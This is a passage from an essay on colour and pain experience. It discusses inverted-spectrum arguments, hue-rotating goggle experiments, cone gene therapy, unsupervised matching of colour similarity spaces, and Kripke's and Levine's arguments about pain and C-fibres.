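So the mice treated the stimulation as sweet, not just as pleasant. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Scientists Turn Tastes On and Off* goes further, saying that the light mimics the perception of sweet and bitter. It quotes Charles Zuker, who led the research, as saying that "taste is all in the brain". The test supports the claim that stimulating the sweet area was like tasting sugar for the mouse, but it can't show what tasting sugar is like for a mouse. If sugar had always given mice the felt quality that quinine gives people, and mice had always been drawn to that quality, they would still have passed all of these tests.

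The same limit applies to the mice that drank the bitter chemical. As with crossed nerves, the researchers changed only the stimulus link. The chemical may well have tasted sweet to the mice, but we can only guess this by assuming that activity in the sweet pathway still felt the way it always had. The mice therefore aren't evidence that the brain link is contingent.

### New cone signals in monkeys and people

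One of the best-known experiments on colour vision used squirrel monkeys, which, unlike people, cannot say what they see. Males of this species lack one of the three cone pigments and so confuse some colours, much as people with red-green colour blindness do. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso, Jay Neitz and colleagues injected a virus carrying the gene for the human L-cone pigment behind the retinas of two adult males. The monkeys had learned to earn juice by touching a patch of coloured dots among grey dots of varying brightness. Before the treatment they could not find the patch when it had certain blue-green or reddish-violet hues. About twenty weeks after the treatment they could, and the improvement lasted for more than two years.

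Many researchers had expected that an adult brain couldn't use a kind of signal it had never received. The result suggests that the monkeys' existing circuits could compare the new cone signals with the old ones. It doesn't show whether the monkeys saw new hues, because they could have found the patch either by seeing red and green for the first time or by seeing familiar blues and yellows in places that used to look grey.

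A person given this treatment could at least try to describe the change, but it is not yet routine care for colour-blind people. *Dyschromatopsia*, a review of colour-vision deficiency, says red-green colour blindness still has no effective treatment. *Cone Opsins and Inherited Retinal Disease*, a 2026 review, says only that gene therapy may soon help patients with inherited colour deficiencies.

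However, doctors have treated people with *achromatopsia*, a rare condition in which none of the cones work. According to *Safety and Vision Outcomes of Subretinal Gene Therapy Targeting Cone Photoreceptors*, the cones do not respond from birth. Patients see with their rods, the cells that other people rely on in dim light, and cannot tell colours apart. Several teams have tried to repair the cones by adding a working copy of the faulty gene.

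The gains so far have been modest. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia* reports that six of 23 trial participants showed some improvement in colour vision. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* describes brain scans of four treated children aged 10 to 15. Two of them had new cone signals in the visual cortex, and these signals formed an orderly map of the visual field that untreated patients did not have.

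In 2023, Ayelet McKyton and colleagues in Jerusalem tested colour vision more directly in three adults and a seven-year-old, each treated in one eye. None reported a dramatic change in everyday vision, but with the treated eye they could pick out a red target that they could not pick out with the other. They described red as glowing or as lying at a different depth from its background. Rods barely respond to long wavelengths, so red things look very dark to someone who sees only with rods. A weak signal from the L cones could make red things stand out.

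We can't easily tell whether these patients saw red. They had known the word all their lives without having the experience other people use it for, so they had nothing to compare the new experience with. "Glowing" might be how someone who has never seen a colour describes one, or it might describe brightness without hue. If the treatment did give them a new felt quality, it also gave their brains a new kind of activity, as we would expect whether the link between brain activity and felt quality is contingent or necessary.

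### A colour called olo

People with ordinary vision can also receive cone signals they have never had before. The sensitivities of the three cone types overlap so much that any natural light exciting the M cones also excites L or S cones. In 2025 James Fong, Hannah Doyle, Ren Ng and colleagues got around this by mapping the cone types in a small patch of a person's retina, tracking the eye's movements, and directing tiny pulses of green laser light only at individual M cones.

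Five people saw the result, three of whom had co-written the study. They described a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen, and the team named it *olo*, after its L, M and S values of 0, 1 and 0. The viewers had to add white light to olo before it matched the purest blue-green that a single wavelength can produce. When the researchers made the laser miss its targets at random, as a control, the viewers saw the laser's ordinary green.

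The vision scientist John Barbur objected that olo isn't a new colour, only a more saturated green. Whether to call it new may be a matter of definition, but viewers did see a colour that fitted next to the blue-greens they knew, further from grey, rather than one unlike every other colour. If cone signals were paired with colours as arbitrarily as words are with meanings, there would have been no reason to expect this, since nobody can work out what a new word means from words that sound like it. The link between stimulus and colour seems to follow rules that extend to signals no eye had sent before. That makes the link less arbitrary in the sense of unexplained, though it leaves open why those rules lead to green at one end and not to red.

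### Six days of blue tomatoes

The experiment closest to the philosophers' question altered every hue at once. Grush, Jaswal and colleagues, in *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum*, mounted a video camera and a pair of sealed display goggles on a bicycle helmet. A laptop shifted the hues by a third of the way around the colour circle, so that red things looked blue, green things looked red and blue things looked green. In terms of the red, green and blue signals in a video picture, the change amounts to

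(R′, G′, B′) = (G, B, R)

where the values on the left are the ones the wearer sees. A ripe tomato has a high R and little else, so it gives a high B′ and looks blue. Greys, in which the three values are equal, stay the same.

Only two people wore the gear, and both were authors of the paper. RG (Rick Grush) wore it for several hours a day for a week. JK wore it for six days without a break, sleeping in a blindfold and showering in the dark with his eyes closed. The paper describes the work as a pilot study, and both men knew its purpose.

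At first, RG and JK both lost colour constancy. Switching on an office lamp changed the hue of everything in the room, and a wooden block seemed to change colour as RG turned it in his hand. Within a few days, objects kept steady colours again. When JK took the gear off, he briefly lost constancy for normal colours and flicked a light switch in wonder at changes nobody else in the room noticed.

But tomatoes did not start to look red again. Both men reported to the end that stop signs looked blue, the sky green and broccoli red. When asked for the "green" block, they quickly learned to hand over the one that looked red to them, but this still felt like translating. A test of how fast JK could name the colours of printed words gave no reliable sign that he had come to associate the colour words with the new colours.

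The men's reactions to colours changed more than how the colours looked to them. They rated the attractiveness of photographs of food and of women before, during and after the experiment. The averages below are in standard deviations from each man's usual rating, so 0 means his usual rating.

| Photographs | Before | Hues first rotated | End of rotation | Normal hues again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
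| Dishes they had rated high | 1.06 | −2.06 | −0.41 | 0.60 |
| Dishes they had rated low | −1.23 | −2.12 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| People they had rated high | 1.07 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| People they had rated low | −1.49 | −1.30 | −1.44 | −1.50 |

Food in the wrong colours disgusted them at first, but by the end their ratings of the better dishes had recovered about half of the initial drop. Some of the recovery probably had nothing to do with colour, because the dishes they had rated low ended well above their starting ratings even in normal colours. That rise could be due to familiarity with the pictures or to hunger, which JK mentioned in his diary.

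### Brain state or use?

Grush and colleagues set out partly to test the philosopher Alva Noë's *enactive* theory, which holds that perceiving a colour is a matter of knowing how its appearance changes as the viewer, the object or the light moves. Red surfaces kept their usual pattern of changes under the goggles, so the theory implies that people who learned to follow that pattern would see them as red again. The return of colour constancy suggests that the two men did learn it, at least in part, but red surfaces still looked blue to them.

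This modestly favours the view that a brain state fixes the felt quality over the view that its use does. The authors suggest that a colour's appearance may be determined by which cells in the retina respond. That can't be quite right, because Land's experiments with a patchwork of coloured papers showed that the same light reaching the eye can look red in one place and green in another. A state further along in the visual system is a better candidate.

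People do adapt to simpler changes of colour within days. Li et al. (2020) had people put on and take off coloured glasses several times a day for five days, to see whether they would adapt faster with practice. In related work with 13 people, the world looked less and less reddish from the moment they put the glasses on. A tint mostly strengthens or weakens the signals from particular cones, and the visual system can compensate by turning them up or down. This can't undo a rotation of hues, which sends each signal to the wrong place. The tomatoes may have stayed blue because six days was too short for the brain to reroute the signals, or because an adult brain can't do it.

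A functionalist can also reply that JK's use of colours had only partly changed. He still had to translate colour words, and food still looked somewhat wrong to him, so the state that tomatoes now caused still had much of the role it had when the sky caused it. Daniel Dennett's account, which the authors discuss, treats the way a colour looks as inseparable from all the reactions it produces. On that account, JK was coming to see tomatoes as red but did not yet do so.

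Two observations from late in the week give this reply some support. JK panicked when everything suddenly looked normal, because he thought the equipment had failed. Then he saw that his hand still looked purple, as it should under rotation, and realised that purple hands had stopped seeming strange. His results also changed in a test where people adjust a coloured picture until it looks grey. People usually overshoot slightly, turning a picture of a banana faintly blue, apparently because they expect bananas to be yellow. JK's overshoot fell from about 3.5% saturation to 0.5%, even for things he hadn't seen while wearing the gear, such as fire engines. Grush and colleagues speculate that he was starting to misremember what the colours had looked like. If so, someone who wore the gear for a year might say that tomatoes looked red again because he had forgotten what red looked like.

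Even a sincere and accurate report that tomatoes looked red again would not have shown that the brain link had changed. The brain might have rerouted its signals so that tomatoes caused the same state as before the experiment, and then only the stimulus link would have changed back. Or tomatoes might still have caused the state that the blue sky used to cause, and that state might have come to have the felt quality of red. Only the second result would be evidence that the same brain state can have different felt qualities, and telling the two apart would require brain recordings as well as the wearer's report.

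## Two people whose red and green are swapped

The two men who wore the hue-rotating goggles noticed that tomatoes had turned blue because they remembered red ones. Someone whose colours had been swapped from birth would have no such memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes two such people, Nonvert and Invert. A ripe tomato looks to Nonvert the way red things look to most people, but it looks to Invert the way grass looks to Nonvert. She learned the word "red" from tomatoes and fire engines, as he did, so they both call the tomato red and stop at red lights. Philosophers call this the *inverted spectrum*, although the light and the tomato are the same for both people and only their experiences differ.

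Locke used a violet and a marigold to tell much the same story. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor turned it into an argument against functionalism in 1972. In outline, it goes like this:

1. We can conceive, without contradiction, that Invert and Nonvert are functionally alike, meaning that their inner states have the same causes and effects, although tomatoes look different to them.
2. Whatever we can conceive in this way is possible.
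3. So two people could be functionally alike and have different felt qualities.
4. If functionalism is true, people who are functionally alike must have the same felt qualities.
5. So functionalism is false.

Other versions of the argument make the two people alike in a different respect. If they are alike only in what they do and would do, the argument threatens behaviourism, the view that having a mind is nothing more than behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. If they are alike in every physical detail, it threatens physicalism, including identity theory. People who are physically alike are also alike in function and behaviour, so the physical version would refute functionalism and behaviourism too. An identity theorist has to reject only this version. If Invert and Nonvert are alike only in function, their brains may still differ physically, and that difference could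 be why tomatoes look different to them.

### From conceivable to possible

Step 2 is doubtful, because people can seem to conceive of impossible things, such as gold with atomic number 78. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if step 2 were sound, philosophers could refute functionalism without mentioning colour, by imagining a *zombie*, a being functionally just like a person but with no experiences. Sydney Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks inverted colours are conceivable and zombies are not. For most philosophers, though, the inverted spectrum adds to the case against functionalism only if it is a more realistic possibility than a zombie.

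Shoemaker began with a case from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a man announces one day that red things look blue to him and blue things look red. The man could relearn the colour words while still remembering how things used to look. He could then lose that memory, and afterwards he would speak and act like everyone else. Shoemaker argued that if the man's colours could differ from other people's for part of his life, they could differ for all of it.

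Daniel Dennett and others doubt the middle of this story. Once the man calls tomatoes "red" without hesitation and has forgotten that they ever looked different, perhaps they look red to him again. The goggles experiment gives this doubt some support, since one wearer stopped finding purple hands strange and may have begun to misremember normal colours.

Block designed another case, *Inverted Earth*, to avoid the problem by changing the person's surroundings instead of their brain. On this planet the sky is yellow and fire hydrants are green, but the inhabitants call the sky "blue" and the hydrants "red". A traveller arrives wearing lenses that reverse all the colours, so everything looks as it did at home. Block argues that after many years the traveller's word "red" will mean green, as it does for the locals. Green hydrants will then cause a state that the traveller uses to think about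 and deal with green things, but that still feels the way seeing red always did.

This argument works only against functionalists who define a state partly by the objects outside the body that it concerns. Those who count only causes and effects inside the body can say that the traveller's functional state never changed. Block also concedes that the example might not work with human physiology, and if so he would use creatures much like us whose physiology allows it.

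### Four colours on a square

Whether anyone could discover Invert's condition depends on how colours resemble one another. Nonvert finds orange more like red than like green, and to escape discovery Invert has to agree with him about this and every other comparison. A *quality space* is a map of felt qualities in which the distance between two qualities stands for how different they seem. A *structure-preserving swap* exchanges the qualities on the map but leaves all the distances the same.

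Suppose red, yellow, green and blue sit at the corners of a square, in that order, and people rate neighbouring colours as 7 apart and opposite colours, such as red and green, as 10 apart. There are 24 ways to reassign the four colours, but only eight keep opposite colours opposite. The first four columns of the table give the colours that things could look to Invert. The last column shows what happens if people rate red and blue as 6 apart instead of 7.

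| Red things look | Yellow things look | Green things look | Blue things look | How far apart red and blue things seem to Invert, if red and blue are 6 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yellow | Green | Blue | 6 |
| Green | Yellow | Red | Blue | 7 |
| Red | Blue | Green | Yellow | 7 |
| Green | Blue | Red | Yellow | 7 |
| Yellow | Red | Blue | Green | 7 |
| Blue | Green | Yellow | Red | 6 |
| Yellow | Green | Blue | Red | 7 |
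| Blue | Red | Yellow | Green | 7 |

All eight rows preserve every distance on the original square, including the second, which swaps red and green. That swap fails when red and blue are only 6 apart. Tomatoes look green to Invert and the sky looks blue, and green and blue are 7 apart, so she finds tomatoes and the sky more different than Nonvert does. The only rows that still preserve every distance are the original and the one that exchanges red with blue and yellow with green.

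Now suppose that red and green are 11 apart, while yellow and blue are still 10 apart. Swapping red with blue and yellow with green now fails too, because red and green things would look blue and yellow to Invert, and so seem only 10 apart. Together, the two small irregularities rule out every swap, provided that people can notice differences that small.

### Is human colour space lopsided?

According to PhilPapers' *The Inverted Spectrum*, philosophers widely, though not universally, accept that at least one sense, usually taken to be colour vision, has the symmetry needed for an undetectable swap. The philosopher C. L. Hardin has argued since the 1980s that colour vision lacks this symmetry. Sundström's *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion* (2002) notes that those who doubt the inverted spectrum have often relied on such asymmetries.

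Some of the evidence comes from counting shades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people can distinguish more hues between red and blue than between yellow and green. If Invert saw every hue as its opposite, some bluish reds that look different to Nonvert would look the same yellowish green to her, and she would fail to tell them apart. By this measure red and blue are further apart than the other neighbours, whereas in the example they were closer together. Either irregularity would make the swap detectable.

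Colours also differ in lightness and in *saturation*, or vividness. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid reds and blues. If Invert's blue and yellow were swapped, she would judge the most vivid "blue" to be lighter than the most vivid "yellow", and ordinary people would disagree. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer pointed out in 1999 that three swaps avoid this difficulty. One swaps red with green, another swaps blue with yellow and black with white, and the third does both. But the difference in the number of shades still counts against the red-green swap. Dark yellow also looks brown, which seems a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue. Similarly, pale bluish red looks pink, while pale greenish yellow still looks much like vivid greenish yellow.

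Rotating the colour circle slightly would be easier to detect than any of these swaps. Red, yellow, green and blue each have a shade that looks unmixed, whereas orange looks both reddish and yellowish. If pure red things looked orange to Invert, she would see a mixture where others see none.

These arguments concern what people could detect in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* explains that a swap counts as detectable if the two people are disposed to behave differently in relevant ways. Invert might live her whole life without encountering a test that revealed her condition.

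### Warm red and cool green

Hardin also argued that red and yellow look warm while green and blue look cool. If warmth is part of how red looks, Invert should find tomatoes cool. One objection is that people learn to associate red with fire and blue with lakes. Invert would have learned the same associations, so the felt quality other people get from grass would seem warm to her because she had always got it from flames.

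Unwin (2012), in *The Language of Colour*, discusses evidence that a colour's warmth is more than a learned association. In an unpublished study by Katra and Wooten, ten people rated eight colour samples from cool to warm. They largely agreed, rating blue coolest and orange warmest on average. Their ratings closely followed estimated activity in the opponent channels, which compare signals from different cones. In 2004, Ou and colleagues asked 14 British and 17 Chinese people to judge 20 colours on ten scales. The two groups differed on whether colours were tense or relaxed and on which they liked, but not on which were warm.

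Neither study can show whether the link between colour and warmth is inborn or learned, because fires are orange and lakes are blue in both Britain and China. The match with the opponent channels doesn't settle this either, since the channels respond to the same lights that people learn to associate with fire. A 1975 study by Morgan and colleagues suggests that the link is learned, because young children were less inclined than adults to connect red with warmth. Unwin replies that inborn connections can take time to develop. He thinks the best evidence would be direct links between the nerve cells that respond to red and yellow and those that respond to warmth on the skin, but researchers have found little sign of them.

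Even if warmth is built in, one swap in the table is still possible. The fifth row exchanges red with yellow and green with blue, so warm colours stay warm and cool ones stay cool. Unwin calls this *diagonal inversion*. To rule it out, he suggests that yellow and green look sharp and citrusy, whereas red and blue do not. An association with lemons and limes might explain this, but he replies that blackcurrants also taste sharp and their colour doesn't look sharp. He admits he has only limited evidence that other people agree.

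The difference in vividness between red and yellow seems to rule out diagonal inversion more simply. Unwin responds in *Why Do Colours Look The Way They Do?* by imagining a "supersaturated" yellow that is related to ordinary yellow as red is to pink. A person who saw tomatoes in this colour would find them as vivid as anyone does. Widening the range of yellows might also create more distinguishable shades between yellow and green. That could remove the other asymmetry, though Unwin says this is uncertain. Nobody has seen such a yellow, but it seems a modest extension of the colours people do see.

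Campbell (2000), in *Physicalism, qualia inversion, and affective states*, argues more broadly against undetectable swaps. He suggests that part of a colour's felt quality is emotional, so swapping the colours would also swap the emotions, which would probably affect behaviour. As with warmth, the argument works only if the emotions belong to the colours themselves, because Invert would share any emotions that people learn from fire, blood or grass.

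### Other creatures and unfamiliar colours

The differences in lightness and in the number of shades are good evidence that a simple red-green swap would be detectable in people with ordinary vision. But functionalism is a theory about every possible mind. Block replies that there could be creatures whose vision is much like ours but lacks the asymmetries, such as people who find a word for light green as natural as English speakers find "pink". Shoemaker suggests a simpler case, a person who sees only black, white and grey, with the shades reversed. If a swap is possible for any such creature, functionalism is false, because functionalists could hardly say that colour experiences are functional states in humans but not in these creatures.

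David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon have argued that no such creature is possible, because every quality space must be asymmetrical. This claim is much stronger than Hardin's, and measurements of human vision cannot establish it. Defending it would require explaining why a creature could not have four colours spaced as in the original square.

Asymmetry also doesn't rule out replacing the colours with entirely new ones. In the example, where red and blue were 6 apart and red and green were 11 apart, the four familiar colours could be arranged in only one way. But four unfamiliar qualities might differ from one another by the same amounts. Joseph Levine suggested that someone might see a "cool red", meaning red without its warmth. Hardin thinks this makes no sense. Unwin agrees that warmth seems essential to red, and says that red without it would be only half a colour. Adding coolness would make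 something alien that barely resembled red. But a replacement need not resemble red, because it only has to relate to the other replacements as red relates to the other familiar colours.

### Newman's theorem

The mathematician Max Newman proved in 1928 that we can learn very little about things from their structure alone. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's view that physics gives us knowledge only of the world's structure. We can take any four objects, such as a key, a coin, a button and a cork, and pair them with red, yellow, green and blue, in that order. We then define the "separation" between two objects as the difference between the colours paired with them. The key and the coin, for example, have a separation of 7 because red and yellow are 7 apart.

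The four objects now have the same structure as the four colours, although nobody has moved or altered them. The method works for any collection with the right number of members. So if we claim only that some relation among a person's experiences has the structure of colour space, we claim little more than that the person has enough experiences.

The usual way to avoid this result is to specify that distances in a quality space stand for how different two experiences seem to the person who has them. This excludes a key and a coin, which aren't experiences, but it doesn't exclude unfamiliar felt qualities, which could seem more or less alike to someone. However, Newman's theorem doesn't prove that suitable qualities exist, because we can't make two experiences seem alike by definition, the way we can set the distance between a key and a coin.

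Some philosophers hold that a felt quality is nothing more than its pattern of similarities to other qualities. On this view, qualities in an asymmetrical quality space can't be swapped or replaced, since whatever occupied the place of red would be red. But red and orange seem alike because of how each looks, which suggests that the similarities depend on the qualities.

If colour space were fully asymmetrical, any swap of colours would have a practical effect, but the asymmetry might still not explain the colours' felt qualities. Unwin reports Levine's objection that an asymmetry between red and yellow does little to explain why green looks green and not blue.

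### People with switched pigments

People do see colours slightly differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1968 experiment in which Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people which light looked pure green, neither bluish nor yellowish. Their answers ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, and a light 15 nanometres from a person's own pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to them. So the same light can look pure green to one person and bluish to another. These people are not like Invert, though, because a simple test reveals the difference.

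A much larger difference might arise genetically. In one form of red-green colour blindness, the M cones contain the pigment that normally belongs in the L cones. In another, the L cones contain the M pigment. Either way, the L and M cones respond alike, so comparing them gives no information. A person who inherited both forms would have the two pigments swapped. The L and M cones would still respond differently, so the person could tell red from green. But if the nerves behind the cones kept their normal connections, a tomato would cause the brain activity that grass causes in other people.

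Vision scientists call this condition *pseudonormal vision*. Martine Nida-Rümelin brought it to philosophers' attention in *Pseudonormal vision* (1996). She pointed out that colour scientists were seriously considering a case many philosophers had called incoherent, in which someone uses colour words and tells colours apart as others do, yet sees green where others see red. In his 1999 response, Peter Ross accepted that such a switch of pigments is possible, but noted that nobody knows whether anyone has it.

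The argument also assumes that a cone's connections depend on its type and not on the pigment it contains. The squirrel monkey experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because the adult monkeys learned to use signals from cones that had received a human pigment. If the visual system can detect which cones respond most to long wavelengths, it might treat switched cones according to their new pigments, and nothing would be inverted.

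Even with fixed connections, switched pigments show that tomatoes look green to these people only if what an experience is like depends entirely on what happens inside the person. A functionalist can reject that assumption. Tomatoes have caused the unusual brain state since birth, and the state has always led the person to say "red", so the functionalist can say that, for that person, seeing red is being in this state. The same brain state would then have one felt quality in this person and another in people with ordinary vision. An identity theorist would say that the state has the same felt quality in everyone, so tomatoes look green to this person, because other people are in that state when they see grass. On this view, the switched pigments would have changed only the stimulus link. The two theories disagree in the same way about the goggles.

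### Matching 93 colours without labels

If human colour space is lopsided enough, we should be able to match one person's colours with another's using only the distances between colours. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tried this with groups of people. They recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, mostly with red-green deficiencies. Each person judged how different the two colours in a pair looked, for at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs of 93 colours (counting each colour paired with itself). Because nobody judged every pair, the researchers combined the answers of 128 people at a time to make one quality space for each group.

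Earlier studies usually compared such maps by assuming that one person's red corresponds to another's. This makes it impossible to discover a swap. Kawakita and colleagues removed the colour names and matched the maps as follows:

1. They listed the distances between all the colours in each group's map.
2. A computer proposed a way to match the colours in one map with those in the other. A colour could be split among several partners if no single partner was clearly best.
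3. The computer compared the distance between each pair of colours in the first map with the distance between their partners in the second, and added up the mismatches.
4. It adjusted the matching to reduce the total, and repeated the search from different starting points.
5. The researchers kept the matching with the lowest total, then restored the colour names to see which colours had found their counterparts.

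The usual formula for the total is

mismatch = Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j in the first map, D′ₖₗ is the distance between colours k and l in the second, and Γᵢₖ is the share of colour i that is matched to colour k. The sum covers every choice of i, j, k and l. The *Gromov-Wasserstein distance* measures how different two maps are by the lowest mismatch among all possible matchings.

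In the square with red and blue 6 apart, matching each colour with itself gives a mismatch of 0. If red and green are swapped, the red-blue distance of 6 is compared with the green-blue distance of 7, and vice versa. If each pair is counted once, the mismatch is (6 − 7)² + (7 − 6)² = 2, so the computer would choose the correct matching. With 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matchings, too many to check individually, so the computer has to search.

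The averages below come from 20 random choices of groups. The columns show how often a colour's true counterpart was its strongest match, in its top three, or in its top five.

| Groups | Strongest match | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

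Most errors within the typical groups were probably near misses, since the right colour was nearly always among the top five. The maps of typical and colour-blind people looked fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.66 between their distances in one example. Matching between the two groups still failed, probably because reds and greens lie close together on colour-blind people's maps.

The results support Hardin's view that human colour space is asymmetrical. If exchanging red with green had left all the distances the same, the computer could not have distinguished the correct matching from the swapped one. But some of the asymmetry may come from the choice of colours, since a set with more reds than greens would be lopsided even if colour space were not.

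The results are weaker evidence about whether people's colours feel the same. Kawakita and colleagues treat a matching structure as necessary for two people to have the same qualia, but not sufficient. If the structures differ, some of the two people's experiences must differ too, assuming that their ratings reflect how the colours look. A match leaves open whether their felt qualities are the same, because one of them might have unfamiliar qualities that fit the same distances.

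The study also compared groups rather than individuals, so if one participant in a group of 128 had unusual experiences, the combined map would hardly show it. The researchers estimate that comparing individuals reliably would require more than 4,000 judgments from each person. In its account of the work, the University of Tokyo (2025) calls the question of whether people see colours the same way "impossible to answer at present".

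Language models, which learn to generate text from large amounts of it, provide a further reason for caution. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 to rate the similarity of colours given as written codes. The matching rate with the typical human map was 91.4% for GPT-4 and 11.8% for GPT-3.5. The researchers do not conclude that GPT-4 has colour experiences. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, makes the same point against reports that the human study showed people share their experiences of colour.

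### Children's colours and adults' brains

Shared language could explain part of the agreement among people. Adults may rate two colours as alike partly because they call both "green", whatever the colours look like to them. Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues (2024), in *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence*, propose that sharing a language may also make the structure of people's experiences more similar. They cite experiments in which Russian speakers were faster than English speakers at telling light blue from dark blue, which have separate basic words in Russian.

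Young children have had less time than adults to learn from language. In *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children*, Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) asked children and adults to judge how similar pairs of colours were on a four-level scale, without having to describe them. BBC Science Focus' *We finally know whether people see colours differently, scientists say* reports that the children's results were almost the same as the adults', with only subtle differences by age and little difference between Japanese and Chinese children. This makes it less likely that adults agree only because they have spent years using colour words. But a child whose red and green had been swapped without changing how similar any two colours looked would have given the same answers.

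Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels at the University of Tübingen compared people's brain activity instead of their judgments. The university's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* explains that they scanned people looking at coloured rings and trained a program to recognise each colour from the brain activity. They then tested the program on people whose colour responses it had not been trained on. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* reports that the program could identify which of several reds, greens and yellows a person was seeing, and that brain responses to colour varied little among the 15 participants.

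If one participant's pigments had been switched and their connections were otherwise normal, the program should have tended to mistake red for green in that person. The study is evidence about the stimulus link, since it suggests that the same colours produce similar brain activity in different people. Bartels says it cannot show how it feels to see red. We can infer similar felt qualities from similar brain activity only if we assume that the brain link is the same in everyone, and the physical version of the inverted spectrum calls that assumption into question.

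## Pain and C-fibres: could the same brain state have felt different?

Philosophers who ask whether a given brain state must always feel the same have usually discussed pain rather than colour, and much of their debate is about the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres.

Taken literally, the sentence is false. The slow, uninsulated C-fibres run between the spinal cord and the rest of the body, so they aren't in the brain, and pain doesn't require them. In *Coding of mechanical pain by myelinated and unmyelinated nociceptors*, Bouchatta, Thorell and colleagues (2026) recorded from single fibres in an arm nerve of 16 volunteers. C-fibres carried signals at about 1 metre per second, but some insulated fibres that respond to painful pressure carried them at about 48 metres per second. When the researchers stimulated one of these fast fibres with a weak current, the volunteer felt a "sharp-stinging"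 pain.

C-fibres can also fire without causing pain. Some respond to gentle touch, and Liljencrantz and Olausson (2014), in *Tactile C fibers and their contributions to pleasant sensations*, argue that these help make stroking pleasant. Sailer, Hausmann and Croy (2020), in *Pleasantness Only?*, caution that their firing does not always go with pleasantness. *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception* describes recordings of 38 C-fibres in three people born insensitive to pain. None of the fibres was the kind that responds to damage. Ten responded to temperature, five responded to gentle touch and 23 carried signals outward from the nervous system.

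Polger and Sufka (2004), in *Closing the Gap on Pain*, suggest reading "C-fibre firing" as a placeholder for whatever process neuroscientists eventually match with pain. Hardcastle (2024), in *Entangled brains and the experience of pains*, argues that pain experiences reflect changing patterns of brain activity that depend on context. The philosophical arguments don't depend on these details, because any pattern of brain activity could replace C-fibre firing in them.

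### Heat and the feeling of heat

In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke (1980) used pain and C-fibres in one of the best-known arguments against the identity theory, though he admitted knowing "virtually nothing about C-fibers". His argument concerns *rigid* terms, which refer to the same thing in every possible world where they refer to anything. "The inventor of bifocals" refers to Benjamin Franklin, but it is not rigid, because someone else could have invented bifocals. Names are rigid. For example, the singer Sting is Gordon Sumner (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2011). Sting could have had a different career, but he could not have been anyone other than Gordon Sumner, because they are the same person.

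Kripke's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Pain" and "C-fibre firing" are both rigid.
2. If two rigid terms refer to the same thing, they refer to the same thing in every possible world where it exists.
3. So if pain is C-fibre firing, neither could exist without the other.
4. It seems that C-fibres could fire without pain, and that pain could occur without C-fibres.
5. An identity theorist has to show that this appearance is an illusion.
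6. The usual way of showing this, which works for heat, does not work for pain.
7. So pain is probably not C-fibre firing.

The argument relies mostly on a comparison with heat. Heat is the motion of molecules (more precisely, the temperature of a gas is their average energy of motion). If so, there could not be heat without molecular motion, yet people seem able to imagine it. Kripke says they are imagining something else, such as a different phenomenon that produces the *sensation* of heat. They might also imagine creatures that stand by a fire and don't feel warm. Both cases are possible, but neither involves heat without molecular motion. People make this mistake easily because they identify heat by the way it feels, and heat can exist without anyone feeling it.

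An identity theorist can't use the same explanation for pain, because pain is the sensation of pain. Heat is distinct from the sensation of heat, so someone can imagine something else that causes the sensation and mistake it for heat. But someone who imagines a feeling of pain without C-fibres is imagining pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. The identity theorist also can't say that C-fibre firing might be painful without being felt as pain, because there is no pain if nobody feels it.

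Kripke also asks what God would have to do to create heat and pain. To create heat, God need only set molecules moving, though making creatures that feel this motion as warmth is a further task. To create C-fibre firing, God need only create creatures with working C-fibres. It seems that God would have to do something more to make them feel the firing as pain, and not "as a tickle, or as warmth, or as nothing". If so, the firing could exist without the pain, and the two are not identical.

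Identity theorists could object that ordinary people sometimes separate pain from the feeling of it, but this doesn't help them much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two conflicting strands in the everyday idea of pain, one that treats a pain as a condition of the body and another that treats it as an experience. In the first sense, perhaps a footballer's ankle can hurt throughout a match although the player notices only afterwards. But we can replace "pain" with "feeling pain" throughout the argument, and there is no further feeling to separate from that.

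A better objection is that the comparison with heat does not establish step 7. If one explanation of an illusion fails, another may succeed, and Kripke acknowledges that his argument is "no proof that no moves are available". Even if he is right, he has shown only that the link between C-fibre firing and pain is contingent. A law of nature could still make C-fibre firing hurt, and that law could have an explanation.

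### From possibility to explanation

In *Materialism and Qualia*, Joseph Levine (1983) thought Kripke had noticed something important but had drawn too strong a conclusion from it. People can conceive of impossible things, so an identity theorist can insist that pain without C-fibres is impossible. Levine replaced Kripke's claim about possibility with one about explanation. He argued that even if pain is C-fibre firing, we don't understand why C-fibre firing should feel the way pain does, and he called this the *explanatory gap*.

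Levine's main evidence is again a contrast with heat. Before people knew what heat was, they knew that it made the mercury in thermometers expand, made some gases rise, and caused sensations of warmth. Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules can do such things. Once we understand this, he says, there is nothing more to understand about heat. The question of why heat feels warm remains, but it is about the sensation, so it belongs with the puzzle about pain.

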